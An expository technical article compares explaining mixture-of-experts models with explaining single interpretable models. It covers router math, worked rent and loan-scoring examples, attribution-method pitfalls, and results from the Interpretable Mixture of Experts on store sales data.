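# Explaining a mixture of experts compared with explaining a single interpretable model

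## What a mixture of experts is and what it means to understand a model

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model that contains several smaller models, the experts, and a router that assigns each input to one or a few of them. A letting agency might use one to predict rents, with one short formula as the expert for flats near the city centre and another for flats further out. The design dates from around 1990, and many large language models now also use it, with neural networks as the experts.

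Explaining a prediction from such a model means explaining why the router picked a particular expert and how that expert got from the input to the output. Even if each expert is simple enough to read in a minute, the model as a whole may still be hard to read. The natural comparison is with a single model that a person can read directly and that predicts just as well.

### Experts and router

A single neural network that has to learn several subtasks tends to learn slowly, because adjusting its weights for one subtask disturbs what it has learned about the others. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, published by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues in 1991, addressed this problem by using separate networks for separate subsets of the cases. A correction then changes only the router and the network responsible for that case. The paper called the router a "gating network"; later papers also call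 it a gate or an assignment module.

The prediction for an input x is a weighted sum:

f(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is the prediction of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives to that expert. The router first computes a score sᵢ(x) for every expert and then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / Σₖ exp(sₖ(x))

The weights are positive and add up to one. Because they depend on x, the whole model can be nonlinear even when every expert is linear. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1994) studies this case. Its routers use linear scores and are nested in a tree, and its experts are linear, with a fixed nonlinear function applied to the output for classification.

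The error that training penalises partly determines how many experts a reader has to look at. Earlier designs compared the correct answer d with the blend of all the experts' outputs and penalised ‖d − Σᵢ gᵢfᵢ‖². Each expert then learns to cancel the error left by the others, and many experts end up contributing to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead proposed Σᵢ gᵢ‖d − fᵢ‖², which requires each expert to produce the whole answer on its own, and then used a logarithmic variant that trained better. The experts then compete, and the system tends to devote one expert to each case. This matters for explanation because the formula of an expert that only corrects other experts' errors means little by itself.

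Jacobs and colleagues tested their mixtures on telling apart four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two resonant frequencies of the voice to describe each utterance. Each expert could draw only one straight line between classes. Mixtures of four or eight experts and ordinary single networks with about as many parameters all classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, the router gave all but two or three experts a weight of practically zero. In the run they plotted, the boundary between two of the vowels still combined pieces of two experts' lines, and the router determined where one piece ended and the other began.

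### Hard and soft routing

Suppose expert 1 predicts a flat's monthly rent in euros as 400 + 20 × area, with the area in square metres, and expert 2 predicts it as 300 + 10 × area. The router gives expert 1 a score of 4 minus the flat's distance to the centre in kilometres, and expert 2 a score of 0. For a flat of 50 square metres, expert 1 predicts 1,400 euros and expert 2 predicts 800.

At 3 kilometres the scores are 1 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Under soft routing the prediction is the weighted sum, 0.731 × 1,400 + 0.269 × 800, or about 1,239 euros. Under hard routing only the top-scoring expert produces the prediction, which is 1,400 euros.

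| Distance (km) | Weight on expert 1 | Soft routing (euros) | Hard routing (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.731 | 1,239 | 1,400 |
| 3.9 | 0.525 | 1,115 | 1,400 |
| 4.1 | 0.475 | 1,085 | 800 |
| 5.0 | 0.269 | 961 | 800 |

Hard routing divides the inputs into regions, one for each expert, and in this example the border is at 4 kilometres. To work out a prediction, a reader checks one distance and does one line of arithmetic, but the prediction jumps by 600 euros at the border. Soft routing smooths out this jump, though the reader then needs both formulas and an exponential.

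Soft and hard routing differ in degree. Jordan and Jacobs showed that the size of the router's coefficients determines how sharply the mixture switches between experts. If the router in the example multiplied its scores by ten, expert 1 would get a weight above 0.9999 at 3 kilometres, and the soft prediction would be 1,400 euros to the nearest euro. If all the coefficients were zero, the mixture would be a fixed average of its experts, and a fixed average of linear formulas is itself a linear formula. Some designs use both kinds of routing. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, train with soft weights and then let only the most probable expert make the prediction.

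### Single models that a person can read

A linear formula multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years of release from prison. For example, it adds one point for two or more prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or later. A person released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, scores 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%.

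A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the path ends in a prediction. Its simplest form is a list of rules. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 factors that American courts use.

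An additive model replaces the fixed multipliers of a linear formula with curves, one for each feature, and adds up their heights. An additive rent model might have one curve for floor area and another for distance that falls steeply over the first few kilometres and then flattens. Because the curves do not interact, additive models keep much of the readability of linear ones, as *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes.

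A model in any of these forms can still be too hard for a person to read. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A comparison therefore has to consider the size of the models as well as their form.

### Local, global and faithful explanations

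A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a bank refused a particular loan, while a global explanation accounts for how the model treats all inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need global explanations to look for bias or gain scientific understanding, and local ones to justify a single decision.

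A model's local and global explanations can differ enormously in length. Rudin describes a credit model that refuses a loan if any one of many conditions holds, such as "at least 4 bad past trades". The full list might run to hundreds of conditions, but a refused client needs to see only one that applies. Similarly, the local explanation of a mixture with hard routing consists of the reason for the routing and one expert's calculation, however many experts there are, while its global explanation has to include the whole router and every expert. So a mixture could easily compare well with a single model on local explanations and badly on global ones.

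An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. A model that a person can read is its own faithful explanation. For other models, researchers usually build a simpler account after the fact. Rudin objects that such an account must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. An approximation can also reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different features. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

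SHAP is among the best-known methods for explaining a prediction after the fact. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from the model's average prediction, reveal the input's features one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's effect can depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so they average it over all possible orders. The resulting values add up exactly to the difference between the average prediction and the prediction being explained.

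The rent example shows what this leaves out. To keep the arithmetic short, the starting point is a single flat of 70 square metres at 5 kilometres, for which the hard-routed mixture predicts 1,000 euros. The flat being explained has 50 square metres, lies at 3 kilometres and gets a prediction of 1,400. If the area changes first, the prediction falls by 200 euros, and the change of distance then raises it by 600. If the distance changes first, the prediction rises by 800, and the smaller area then lowers it by 400. The averages are −300 for area and +700 for distance, which add up to the difference of 400 euros. But 300 euros for 20 square metres is 15 euros per square metre, and no expert in the model uses that rate, since expert 1 uses 20 and expert 2 uses 10. The values correctly summarise a comparison between two flats, but they don't describe the rule that produced either rent.

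A different starting point would also have given different values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method in this family depends on such choices. They cite a test of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A mixture can avoid the problem if its router and experts are all readable. Ismail and colleagues describe each prediction from such a mixture as a "switch statement" that applies a given formula if the input meets a given condition. When the router is a neural network, only the experts' formulas are exact, and explaining the routing decision requires a method like SHAP.

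### Understanding as something a reader can do

Asking people whether an explanation is clear is a poor test of whether it helps them understand a model. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected over 2,100 responses in experiments with several kinds of explanation, and people's ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them predict the model's behavior. Researchers therefore tend to define understanding by how well people perform certain tasks. In simulation, the reader predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input with its output and predicts how the output will change when the input does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the second test to the explanations that language models give of their own answers.

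In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave both tasks to 1,000 people. They analysed the answers of 930 who passed an attention check and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear formula whose total becomes a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. The data were artificial and easy enough that every type of model could reach 100% accuracy.

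People simulated the tree correctly 77% of the time, the logistic regression 64% and the neural network 60%. On the "what if" task, they were correct 77%, 62% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models of equal accuracy can differ considerably in how well people use them.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a model performs on an input, as a rough measure of how much work it takes a person to follow the model. In one of their trees, one input took 17 operations and another took 32 because its path was longer. People took longer when there were more operations, whatever the type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. The counts for logistic regression and neural networks did not overlap, so the data cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the model type. The count is still a useful first estimate for mixtures, because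 it treats steps in the router and steps in the experts the same way.

Another task is to find a model's errors. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. A doctor who can see how the model uses asthma in its prediction can object. In a mixture of experts, asthma might affect the prediction through an expert or through the router. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured error-finding separately from simulation by asking people to estimate the prices of unusual apartments for which the model's prediction was far off.

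### The conditions of a fair comparison

The question is whether a reader with a particular task finds the two-part explanation of a mixture harder to use than one interpretable model of the same accuracy. The mixture adds a routing step and usually more formulas, which could make it harder to use. But Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time, and a router might do the same.

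The mixture and the single model have to be equally accurate, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effort of reading a model with the benefit of better predictions. The single model also has to be a good one of its kind. Rudin notes that older methods for building trees may use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy, and a mixture would look compact beside such a tree only because the tree is needlessly large. Training may also leave the mixture with experts that never receive any weight, and these shouldn't count toward its size because nobody needs to read them.

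The comparison also has to specify the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that faithful explanations worked best for checking whether a model used forbidden features, while explanations that captured the main trend and ignored small fluctuations worked best for counterfactual simulation. For plain simulation, short explanations worked best when time was limited, but faithful ones did equally well when it wasn't.

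Finally, the router is part of what the reader has to understand. In the rent example it adds a single question about distance, and with hard routing the mixture is a small decision tree with a formula at the end of each branch. Whether this is called a mixture or a single model, the count should include the question and both formulas. If the router is a neural network, the two formulas stay just as short, but a reader who wants to simulate the model from the input alone has to work through the network first.

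## Why an expert's formula is not enough without the routing decision

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a mixture of two linear experts, where a higher score means a better risk. Expert 1 computes 20 + 0.4x and expert 2 computes 5 + 0.4x, where x is annual income in thousands of euros. The router sends applicants with incomes below €50,000 to expert 1 and everyone else to expert 2. Both formulas add 0.4 points for each extra thousand euros, so someone who saw only the formulas would conclude that a higher income always helps.

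An applicant with an income of 49 scores 20 + 19.6 = 39.6, and the same applicant with an income of 51 scores 5 + 20.4 = 25.4. The raise adds 0.8 points under either formula, but it also switches the applicant to expert 2, whose formula starts 15 points lower. A mixture could learn this from data in which people with incomes above 50 tend to ask for much larger loans and so repay less reliably than their income suggests. Each formula correctly describes what its expert computes, but someone who read only the formulas would wrongly conclude that this raise increases the score.

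### The two parts of an input's effect

Soft routing spreads the loss of 15 points over a range of incomes, so that it shows up in the slope of the prediction. Applying the product rule to the mixture's weighted sum gives

df/dx = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · dfᵢ/dx + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dgᵢ/dx

The first sum is the weighted average of the experts' slopes, and it is the part the experts' explanations show. The second sum comes from the router. As x changes, weight moves from one expert to another, and this changes the prediction even if every expert's output stays the same. *Extending Mixture of Experts Model to Investigate Heterogeneity of Trajectories* (2020) therefore calls the experts' coefficients "direct" and the router's coefficients "indirect".

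For the lender, let the weight on expert 2 be the logistic function of (x − 50)/5:

g₂(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 50)/5))

Expert 2 has weight g₂, and expert 1 has the remaining weight, 1 − g₂. At an income of 50 thousand, both weights are 0.5, and g₂ grows by 0.05 per thousand. Expert 1 predicts a score of 40 there, and expert 2 predicts 25. Each expert's prediction rises by 0.4 per thousand, so the weighted average of their slopes is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The change in the weights contributes 40 × (−0.05) + 25 × 0.05 = −0.75, so the slope of the combined score is 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35.

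| Income (thousands) | Weight on expert 2 | Score | Slope from the experts | Slope from the router | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.002 | 27.96 | 0.400 | −0.007 | 0.393 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 31.73 | 0.400 | −0.053 | 0.347 |
| 40 | 0.119 | 34.21 | 0.400 | −0.315 | 0.085 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 32.50 | 0.400 | −0.750 | −0.350 |
| 60 | 0.881 | 30.79 | 0.400 | −0.315 | 0.085 |
| 80 | 0.998 | 37.04 | 0.400 | −0.007 | 0.393 |

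As income rises from about 41.7 to 58.3, the score falls from 34.3 points to 30.7, but it rises with income everywhere else. The column for the experts is the same in every row, so a reader can't tell from it that the score dips.

The second sum becomes easier to read after one more step. *Router Drift Control* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, works out how the output responds to the router's scores while the set of selected experts stays fixed. A small increase in the score of expert j changes the output by gⱼ(fⱼ − f) times that increase. In other words, the output moves towards expert j's prediction, and it moves further if expert j already has a lot of weight or disagrees strongly with the mixture. Adding this up over the experts turns the router's part of the slope into Σⱼ gⱼ(fⱼ − f) · dsⱼ/dx. With two experts it shortens to

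g₁g₂ · (f₂ − f₁) · d(s₂ − s₁)/dx

At an income of 50 this is 0.25 × (−15) × 0.2 = −0.75, as before. The router's part is large when both experts have substantial weight, their predictions are far apart and the scores diverge quickly as the input changes. If any of these three factors is close to zero, the slope of the combined prediction comes almost entirely from the experts' slopes.

Under soft routing, experts can cause trouble even when their formulas agree at the border, so the 15-point gap between the formulas is not the only problem. *Identification in (Endogenously) Nonlinear SVARs Is Easier Than You Think* (2026), an economics paper about models that switch between linear rules, points out that the slope of a smooth blend is not a weighted average of the slopes of the rules. It plots a case in which the blend reverses direction but the hard-switched version never does.

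The lender's model would show the same effect if expert 1's formula were 39 + 0.02x and expert 2's were 20 + 0.4x. Both formulas rise with income, and both give 40 points at an income of 50. At an income of 38, expert 2's formula gives 4.56 fewer points than expert 1's, and the router gives expert 2 more weight as income grows. The experts contribute a slope of about +0.05 there and the router about −0.07, so the score falls slightly as income rises.

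The economics paper's remedy is to compute the hard-routed prediction and then average it over a small window of neighbouring inputs. If the hard-routed prediction has no jumps, a condition that is hard to meet, the slope of this average is a weighted average of the experts' slopes, so rising formulas always produce a rising curve.

### Jumps at region borders

A hard-routed mixture has a jump somewhere along a border unless the two experts give the same output at every point on it. The lender's border depends on income alone. If both formulas also contained the applicant's debts, their outputs would have to match at an income of 50 for every possible amount of debt, which requires the same coefficient on debt in both. The economics paper imposes this restriction on its models by allowing only the coefficient on the variable that triggers the switch to change, along with the intercept if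 that is needed for the lines to meet. Two experts with different coefficients on debt will give different outputs almost everywhere along the border.

The usual training objectives for mixtures contain no such restriction. Ismail and colleagues even add a term that favours experts whose predictions differ, because this helps the router distinguish them. This term may improve accuracy, but it does not keep jumps small.

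Explanation methods that rely on slopes also fail at jumps. Integrated Gradients, for example, moves in small steps along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained, multiplies the slope by the length of each step, and adds up the results. For a smooth model, the total equals the difference between the two predictions. When income goes from 49 to 51, the hard-routed score has a slope of 0.4 on both sides of the border, so the method gives a change of +0.8. The real change is −14.2, because the score also drops by 15 points at the border. Smaller steps don't help, because the slopes on either side don't include that drop.

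*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of gap in a language model built as a mixture of experts. The router in such a model blends a few experts with continuous weights, but each expert is still either selected or left out. Across 60 questions, the gap stayed large and unstable as the number of steps increased. The paper attributes this to the model rerouting along the path, not to a defect in the method. SHAP compares predictions instead of slopes, so it would correctly attribute −14.2 to income. As with the rents, though, it would not show the rule that produced the number.

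### The distance to the border

Under hard routing, the coefficient of 0.4 gives the exact effect of any change in income that keeps the applicant in the same region. For an applicant with an income of 30 thousand, it holds for any raise under 20 thousand. For an applicant with an income of 49 thousand, it fails for a raise of one thousand. Both applicants would receive the same formula as their explanation, so they also need to know how far they are from the border.

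*RouterInterp* (2026) defines a measure of this, the routing margin, as the gap between an expert's router score and the score it must exceed to be selected. If the router selects only one expert, the score to exceed is the highest among the others. In the lender's model, expert 1 has a score of 0 and expert 2 a score of (x − 50)/5, so expert 1's margin is 4 at an income of 30 and 0.2 at an income of 49. Dividing a margin by the rate at which the two scores diverge, here 0.2 per thousand, gives the distance to the income at which the router switches experts. That distance is 20 thousand in the first case and 1 thousand in the second.

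Each input that the router uses, including those that no expert uses, has its own distance to the border. Suppose the router also added 0.1 to expert 2's score for each further year that an applicant stays at the same address. After a little more than two years, the applicant with an income of 49 would cross the border with no change in income, and the applicant's score would drop by 15 points. Neither formula contains the address, so an explanation based on the formulas could not list it as a possible reason.

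The question "What would I have to change?" is harder still, because the answer may lie in another region. Suppose an applicant with an income of 60 scores 29 and wants to reach 35. According to expert 2's formula, the applicant needs an income of 75. But any income from 37.5 to just under 50 would also be enough, since expert 1 handles those applicants. The smallest change that helps is therefore to earn, or report, about 10 thousand less. A lender would want to know this before using the model, and would not discover it by checking each expert separately.

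Dividing the margin by a fixed rate works because the router's scores are linear. If the router is a neural network, the rate changes from point to point and the result is only an estimate. With many experts, there are also many borders to check, and exact answers can require a lot of computation.

### Reading the router's coefficients

A linear router looks as easy to read as a linear expert, since it has one coefficient per input for each expert. But softmax makes these coefficients redundant. Let the score of expert i be sᵢ(x) = aᵢ + bᵢx, and add the same numbers c and d to every expert's aᵢ and bᵢ. Then

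exp(aᵢ + c + (bᵢ + d)x) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + c + (bₖ + d)x) = exp(aᵢ + bᵢx) / Σₖ exp(aₖ + bₖx)

because the factor exp(c + dx) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. With several inputs the same holds for adding one vector to every expert's coefficients.

The lender's router has the scores 0 and −10 + 0.2x. Subtracting 0.3x from both gives −0.3x and −10 − 0.1x. This changes expert 2's coefficient on income from +0.2 to −0.1, but every applicant still gets the same weights. Someone who looked only at the −0.1 would think that a higher income makes expert 2 less likely, when it makes expert 2 more likely. Income affects the weights only through the difference between the two experts' coefficients, which is 0.2 in both versions.

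Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, prove that under fairly mild conditions this is the only freedom of its kind. If two mixtures with softmax routers and normally distributed errors describe the data identically, they have the same experts, possibly listed in a different order, and their router coefficients differ only by a common shift. *Revisiting Incremental Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms with Applications to Mixture of Experts* (2026) removes this freedom by setting one expert's router coefficients to zero. With p inputs and e experts, this leaves (p + 1)(e − 1) router coefficients to read instead of (p + 1)e.

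The remaining coefficients are usually read as changes in log-odds relative to the expert whose coefficients are zero. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, give an example with 200 simulated observations in two clusters, where gender is the router's only input. The estimated coefficient is 2.79, and exp(2.79) is about 16, so the odds of belonging to the second cluster are about 16 times as high for men as for women. For the lender, the coefficient of 0.2 means that each extra thousand of income multiplies the odds of being routed to expert 2 rather than expert 1 by exp(0.2), or about 1.22.

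With three or more experts, a single router coefficient does not show whether an expert's weight rises or falls with a feature. Suppose the router coefficients on income are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for experts 1, 2 and 3. An expert's weight grows with income only while its coefficient is above the weighted average of all the coefficients. At low incomes, expert 1 has most of the weight, so the average is close to 0 and expert 2 gains weight. At high incomes, the average approaches 0.2 and expert 2 loses weight to expert 3. A reader therefore has to compare all the coefficients at the income in question.

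### What the routing decision leaves open

If the applicant with an income of 51 learns only that expert 2 handled the application because the income was above 50, they know which expert was chosen and why. They still don't know that the score was 25.4 or whether a further raise would help.

The router alone doesn't show whether the routing mattered. If expert 2's formula were 20 + 0.4x, the same as expert 1's, crossing the border would change nothing. If it were 35 + 0.4x, crossing would gain the applicant 15 points. The router could be identical in both cases. The factor f₂ − f₁ in the router's part of the slope comes from the experts, so a reader needs their formulas to work out the router's effect.

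How much each half of the explanation reveals depends on where an input enters the model. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter distinguish mixtures in which the inputs affect the experts, the router, both or neither, and warn that how to interpret an analysis depends fundamentally on which of these the researcher chose. If the lender's experts were the constants 20 and 5, income would appear in no expert's formula but would still determine every score through the router. If the router ignored income, only the first sum would remain. In the lender's actual model, income affects both the experts and the router, so its effect is the sum of the two parts.

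Estimating the two parts from data can also be difficult. Bariletto and colleagues show that when all the experts are linear, a small change in an expert's slope has the same mathematical form as a certain joint change in the router's slope and the expert's intercept. If a mixture has more experts than the data call for, this overlap makes the coefficients converge much more slowly as the sample grows. Two lenders with similar customers could then get models that predict almost the same scores but divide the effect of income differently between router and experts. Each explanation would still be faithful to its model, but it would be weak evidence about borrowers.

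With the lender's original formulas, the soft score equals 20 + 0.4x − 15g₂(x). This depends on income alone, so it can be presented more simply as one plotted curve that shows the rise, the dip and the second rise. An additive model could contain exactly this curve, and a reader would have no reason to prefer the version with two formulas and a router. But if the two experts give debt different weights, the effect of debt depends on income, and no sum of separate curves for income and debt can reproduce the mixture.

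### Inputs far from any border

Far from the border, an applicant needs only the chosen expert's formula. At an income of 20, the soft score differs from expert 1's prediction by 0.04 points and the slope by 0.007. At 25 thousand from the border, the score still differs by only about 0.1 points. With hard routing, the score and the expert's prediction are identical inside a region, so the formula exactly answers every "what if" question that stays within it. The formula that Ismail and colleagues print for electricity demand is an explanation of this kind.

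How common this is depends on the data as much as on the model. The dip in the lender's score affects hardly anyone if few applicants earn between 40 and 60 thousand, but if most earn about 50 thousand, the experts' formulas mislead most applicants.

Published figures on how often each expert has the largest weight do not show whether its formula alone gives the predictions. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, combine a linear softmax router with three kinds of expert: a shallow decision tree, a linear classifier and a classifier with quadratic boundaries. On a dataset about the choice of actions in a simulated control task, the tree had the largest weight in 100% of cases. On a dataset about two varieties of rice, the shares were 42% for the tree, 24% for the linear classifier and 34% for the quadratic one.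 However, the model blends the experts' predictions, and these shares count only which expert has the largest weight. In the lender's model, expert 2 would be counted as the top expert at an income of 52, with a weight of 0.60, although it predicts 25.8 and the blended score is 31.8. A share of 100% therefore means that the same expert is on top in every case, but its formula alone gives the predictions only if its weight is also close to one.

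When a single expert's share exceeds 90%, Chatterjee and colleagues also train that kind of expert alone and report the better of the two accuracies. This check is sensible for explanation too, because if the expert alone does as well, the lender can drop the router and use a single interpretable model.

In the remaining cases, the missing information can be short. Under hard routing, "Your score is 20 + 0.4 × income, for incomes below 50" is a complete account of income for everyone in expert 1's region, and it is one number longer than the formula. If a linear router uses several inputs, the reader can answer questions about changing one input at a time from a range for each input. For changes to several inputs at once, the reader needs the router's inequalities, one for each competing expert, each as long as a linear formula.

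## Store sales and electricity demand: the Interpretable Mixture of Experts

The lender's mixture had one input and two experts, so a single curve could show everything it did. Ismail and colleagues built much larger mixtures for real data, such as daily shop sales and hourly electricity demand, and compared their errors with those of single interpretable models. They published their system, the Interpretable Mixture of Experts, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. In its most readable form, both the experts and the router can be linear formulas. A person could in principle read all of them, so the important questions are how long that takes and how much more accurate the mixture is than a single interpretable model.

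### Experts and a router that uses past errors

The experts can be any readable model that gradient-based training can adjust. Ismail and colleagues used linear formulas and soft decision trees. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at each branching point. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a soft tree that instead computes a weighted sum of all the features at each branching point and turns the sum into a probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed answer.

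The router receives the same features as the experts. For time-ordered data, it also receives each expert's error from the previous time step. Conditions usually change slowly, so an expert that did badly yesterday may do badly today. The router uses only errors that are already known when the forecast is due. The experts do not receive these errors, because Ismail and colleagues consider past errors a more natural explanation for a routing decision than for a prediction.

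From these inputs the router computes a probability for each expert, and once training is over, the most probable expert makes the prediction alone.

### Five penalties and two training stages

Training minimises a sum of five penalties:

L = L_pred + β L_util + γ L_div + δ L_smooth + λ L_router

The Greek letters are weights that Ismail and colleagues chose separately for each dataset.

L_pred measures prediction errors with the logarithmic objective of Jacobs and colleagues. Apart from a constant, it is −log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖y − fᵢ(x)‖²/2), where wᵢ is the router's weight on expert i and y is the correct answer. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one predicts 1 too high and the other 1 too low. Their average is correct, but the penalty is 0.5 because each expert is off by 1. This objective suits a system that will later use only one expert at a time.

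L_util discourages leaving experts unused. It averages exp(−Uᵢ) over the experts and subtracts a constant, where Uᵢ is expert i's average weight across the data. With two experts, the penalty is 0.239 if they share the cases equally, 0.288 if the split is 90 to 10, and 0.316 if one expert gets every case. The penalty rises only slightly as the split becomes less even, so experts can specialise in groups of different sizes.

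L_div rewards experts for producing different outputs. Ismail and colleagues set its weight to zero for the store sales and main electricity models, but it reduced the mean squared error from 0.055 to 0.047 in forecasts of oil temperature in electrical transformers 168 steps ahead.

L_smooth penalises changes in the router's weights from one time step to the next. This helps the reader because the same formula is more likely to explain several days in a row. L_router is the squared error of a prediction that the router makes while it trains. Nobody uses this prediction after training, but learning to make it helps the router choose experts.

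Ismail and colleagues first train the experts and the router together until the total penalty stops falling. They then freeze the experts and train the router alone on L_pred, so that it learns to choose among fixed formulas.

### Four versions of the system

In the fully readable version, a person can read both the router, which is usually linear, and the experts. Another version keeps the readable experts but uses a neural network as the router, so a person can directly read only the experts' formulas.

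The remaining two versions add a pretrained neural network to the set of experts. One version uses readable routers and the other uses neural routers. In both, a first router decides whether a case goes to the neural network, and if it doesn't, a second router picks one of the readable experts. With a single router, the network could take most of the cases because its training gives it a head start over the other experts. A further penalty on the network's share of the cases lets the user control how many predictions come with a readable formula.

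Readable experts are useful even with a neural router. Ismail and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which the correct answer equals the first feature in one group of cases, the second in another and the third in a third group. With a linear router, each expert gave the highest weight to the right feature. With a neural router, the expert that handled most of the first group gave the highest weight to the second feature, a mistake that anyone could see by looking at its weights.

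### Accuracy on store sales

The Rossmann dataset covers 1,115 shops in a drugstore chain. The task is to predict a shop's sales on a given day from 30 features, including the number of customers, any promotion and the distance to the nearest competitor. The measure is the root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the sales and gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
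| One linear formula | 1,499 |
| One additive model | 1,497 |
| One soft decision tree | 1,181 |
| 20 linear experts, linear router | 1,299 |
| 20 tree experts, linear router | 821 |
| 20 linear experts, neural router | 671 |
| 20 tree experts, neural router | 548 |
| One neural network | 458 |

A single soft tree has a lower error than the fully readable mixture of 20 linear experts. The gap is 117 and the mixture's error has a spread of 97, so the tree's lead is not secure, but there is no sign that the mixture does better. The tree might also improve with different training. Frosst and Hinton trained soft trees to imitate a neural network's predictions on handwritten digits, which raised their accuracy from 94.45% to 96.76% without changing the form of the model.

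The mixture of 20 trees with a linear router is far more accurate than the single tree. It also has the best result on this dataset of any model whose parts all have a readable form.

Most of the improvement with linear experts came from replacing the linear router with a neural one. Going from one linear formula to 20 with a linear router reduced the error by 201, and switching to a neural router reduced it by another 627, although the experts were still linear formulas. With tree experts, the same switch reduced the error by 273. The experts can stay simple because the neural router handles the difficult part of the problem, dividing the shops and days in complicated ways so that simple formulas do well inside each group.

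Chatterjee and colleagues keep the router linear and vary the kind of expert. They argue that a mixture made only of trees often needs a more complex tree to fit a difficult region. On the Rossmann data, however, mixing linear and tree experts under a neural router gave an error of 565, no better than trees alone.

The additive model did no better than the linear formula. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of model, in which a small neural network learns a curve for each feature. Since the curves alone helped so little, much of what the linear formula misses probably lies in how features combine. An additive model with extra terms for pairs of features could capture some of that and still count as a single interpretable model. Ismail and colleagues did not test one here, so the best single interpretable model for these data may be better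 than the table suggests.

The versions that included a neural network as an expert had the lowest error, 452, and sent 43% of the cases to readable trees. On those cases, Ismail and colleagues found an error of 92 for a single soft tree, 98 for a mixture without the neural network, and 121 for the neural network. On the other, harder cases, the errors were 1,292 for the single tree, 842 for the mixture and 570 for the network. The mixture therefore improved on the single tree only on the harder cases.

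The smoothness penalty mattered most in training. Without it, the error of the fully readable linear mixture rose from 1,299 to 1,482, almost that of a single linear formula. Leaving out any other part that Ismail and colleagues tested raised the error by 17 to 71, less than the spread of 97. They also trained two designs from the literature on large neural networks, using the same one-expert rule for predictions, and got errors of 1,575 and 2,840. A mixture can therefore be longer and less accurate than one linear formula if its training doesn't suit the task.

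### How much there is to read

A linear formula for the Rossmann data has 31 numbers, one for each of the 30 features and an intercept. Twenty linear experts therefore have 20 × 31 = 620. The router has a separate formula for each expert, with 30 coefficients for the features, 20 for the experts' past errors and an intercept. The router therefore has 20 × 51 = 1,020 numbers, and the whole mixture has 1,640. Only differences between router scores matter, so fixing one expert's score at zero would remove 51 numbers and leave 1,589.

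The router has more numbers than all the experts together. It also grows faster, because each new expert adds a formula to the router and one more past error to every existing formula. A mixture of n experts has n² + 62n numbers in total. Ismail and colleagues found that the error kept falling until they had about 40 linear experts, and a mixture of that size with a linear router would have 4,080 numbers. They note that fewer experts may be better for interpretability.

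The past errors account for 400 of the 1,640 numbers. Leaving them out raised the error of the readable linear mixture from 1,299 to 1,339, a difference too small to justify 400 extra numbers for someone who intends to read the model. With a neural router, leaving them out made more difference, raising the error from 671 to 745.

The single soft tree isn't short either. Its depth is 5, so it has 31 branching points with 31 numbers each and 32 leaves with one number each, or 993 numbers in total. Frosst and Hinton point out that a soft tree is "a hierarchical mixture of experts" in which each expert's answer is the same for every input. The choice on Rossmann is therefore partly between two kinds of mixture, one in which only the routing depends on the input and one in which the experts' formulas do too.

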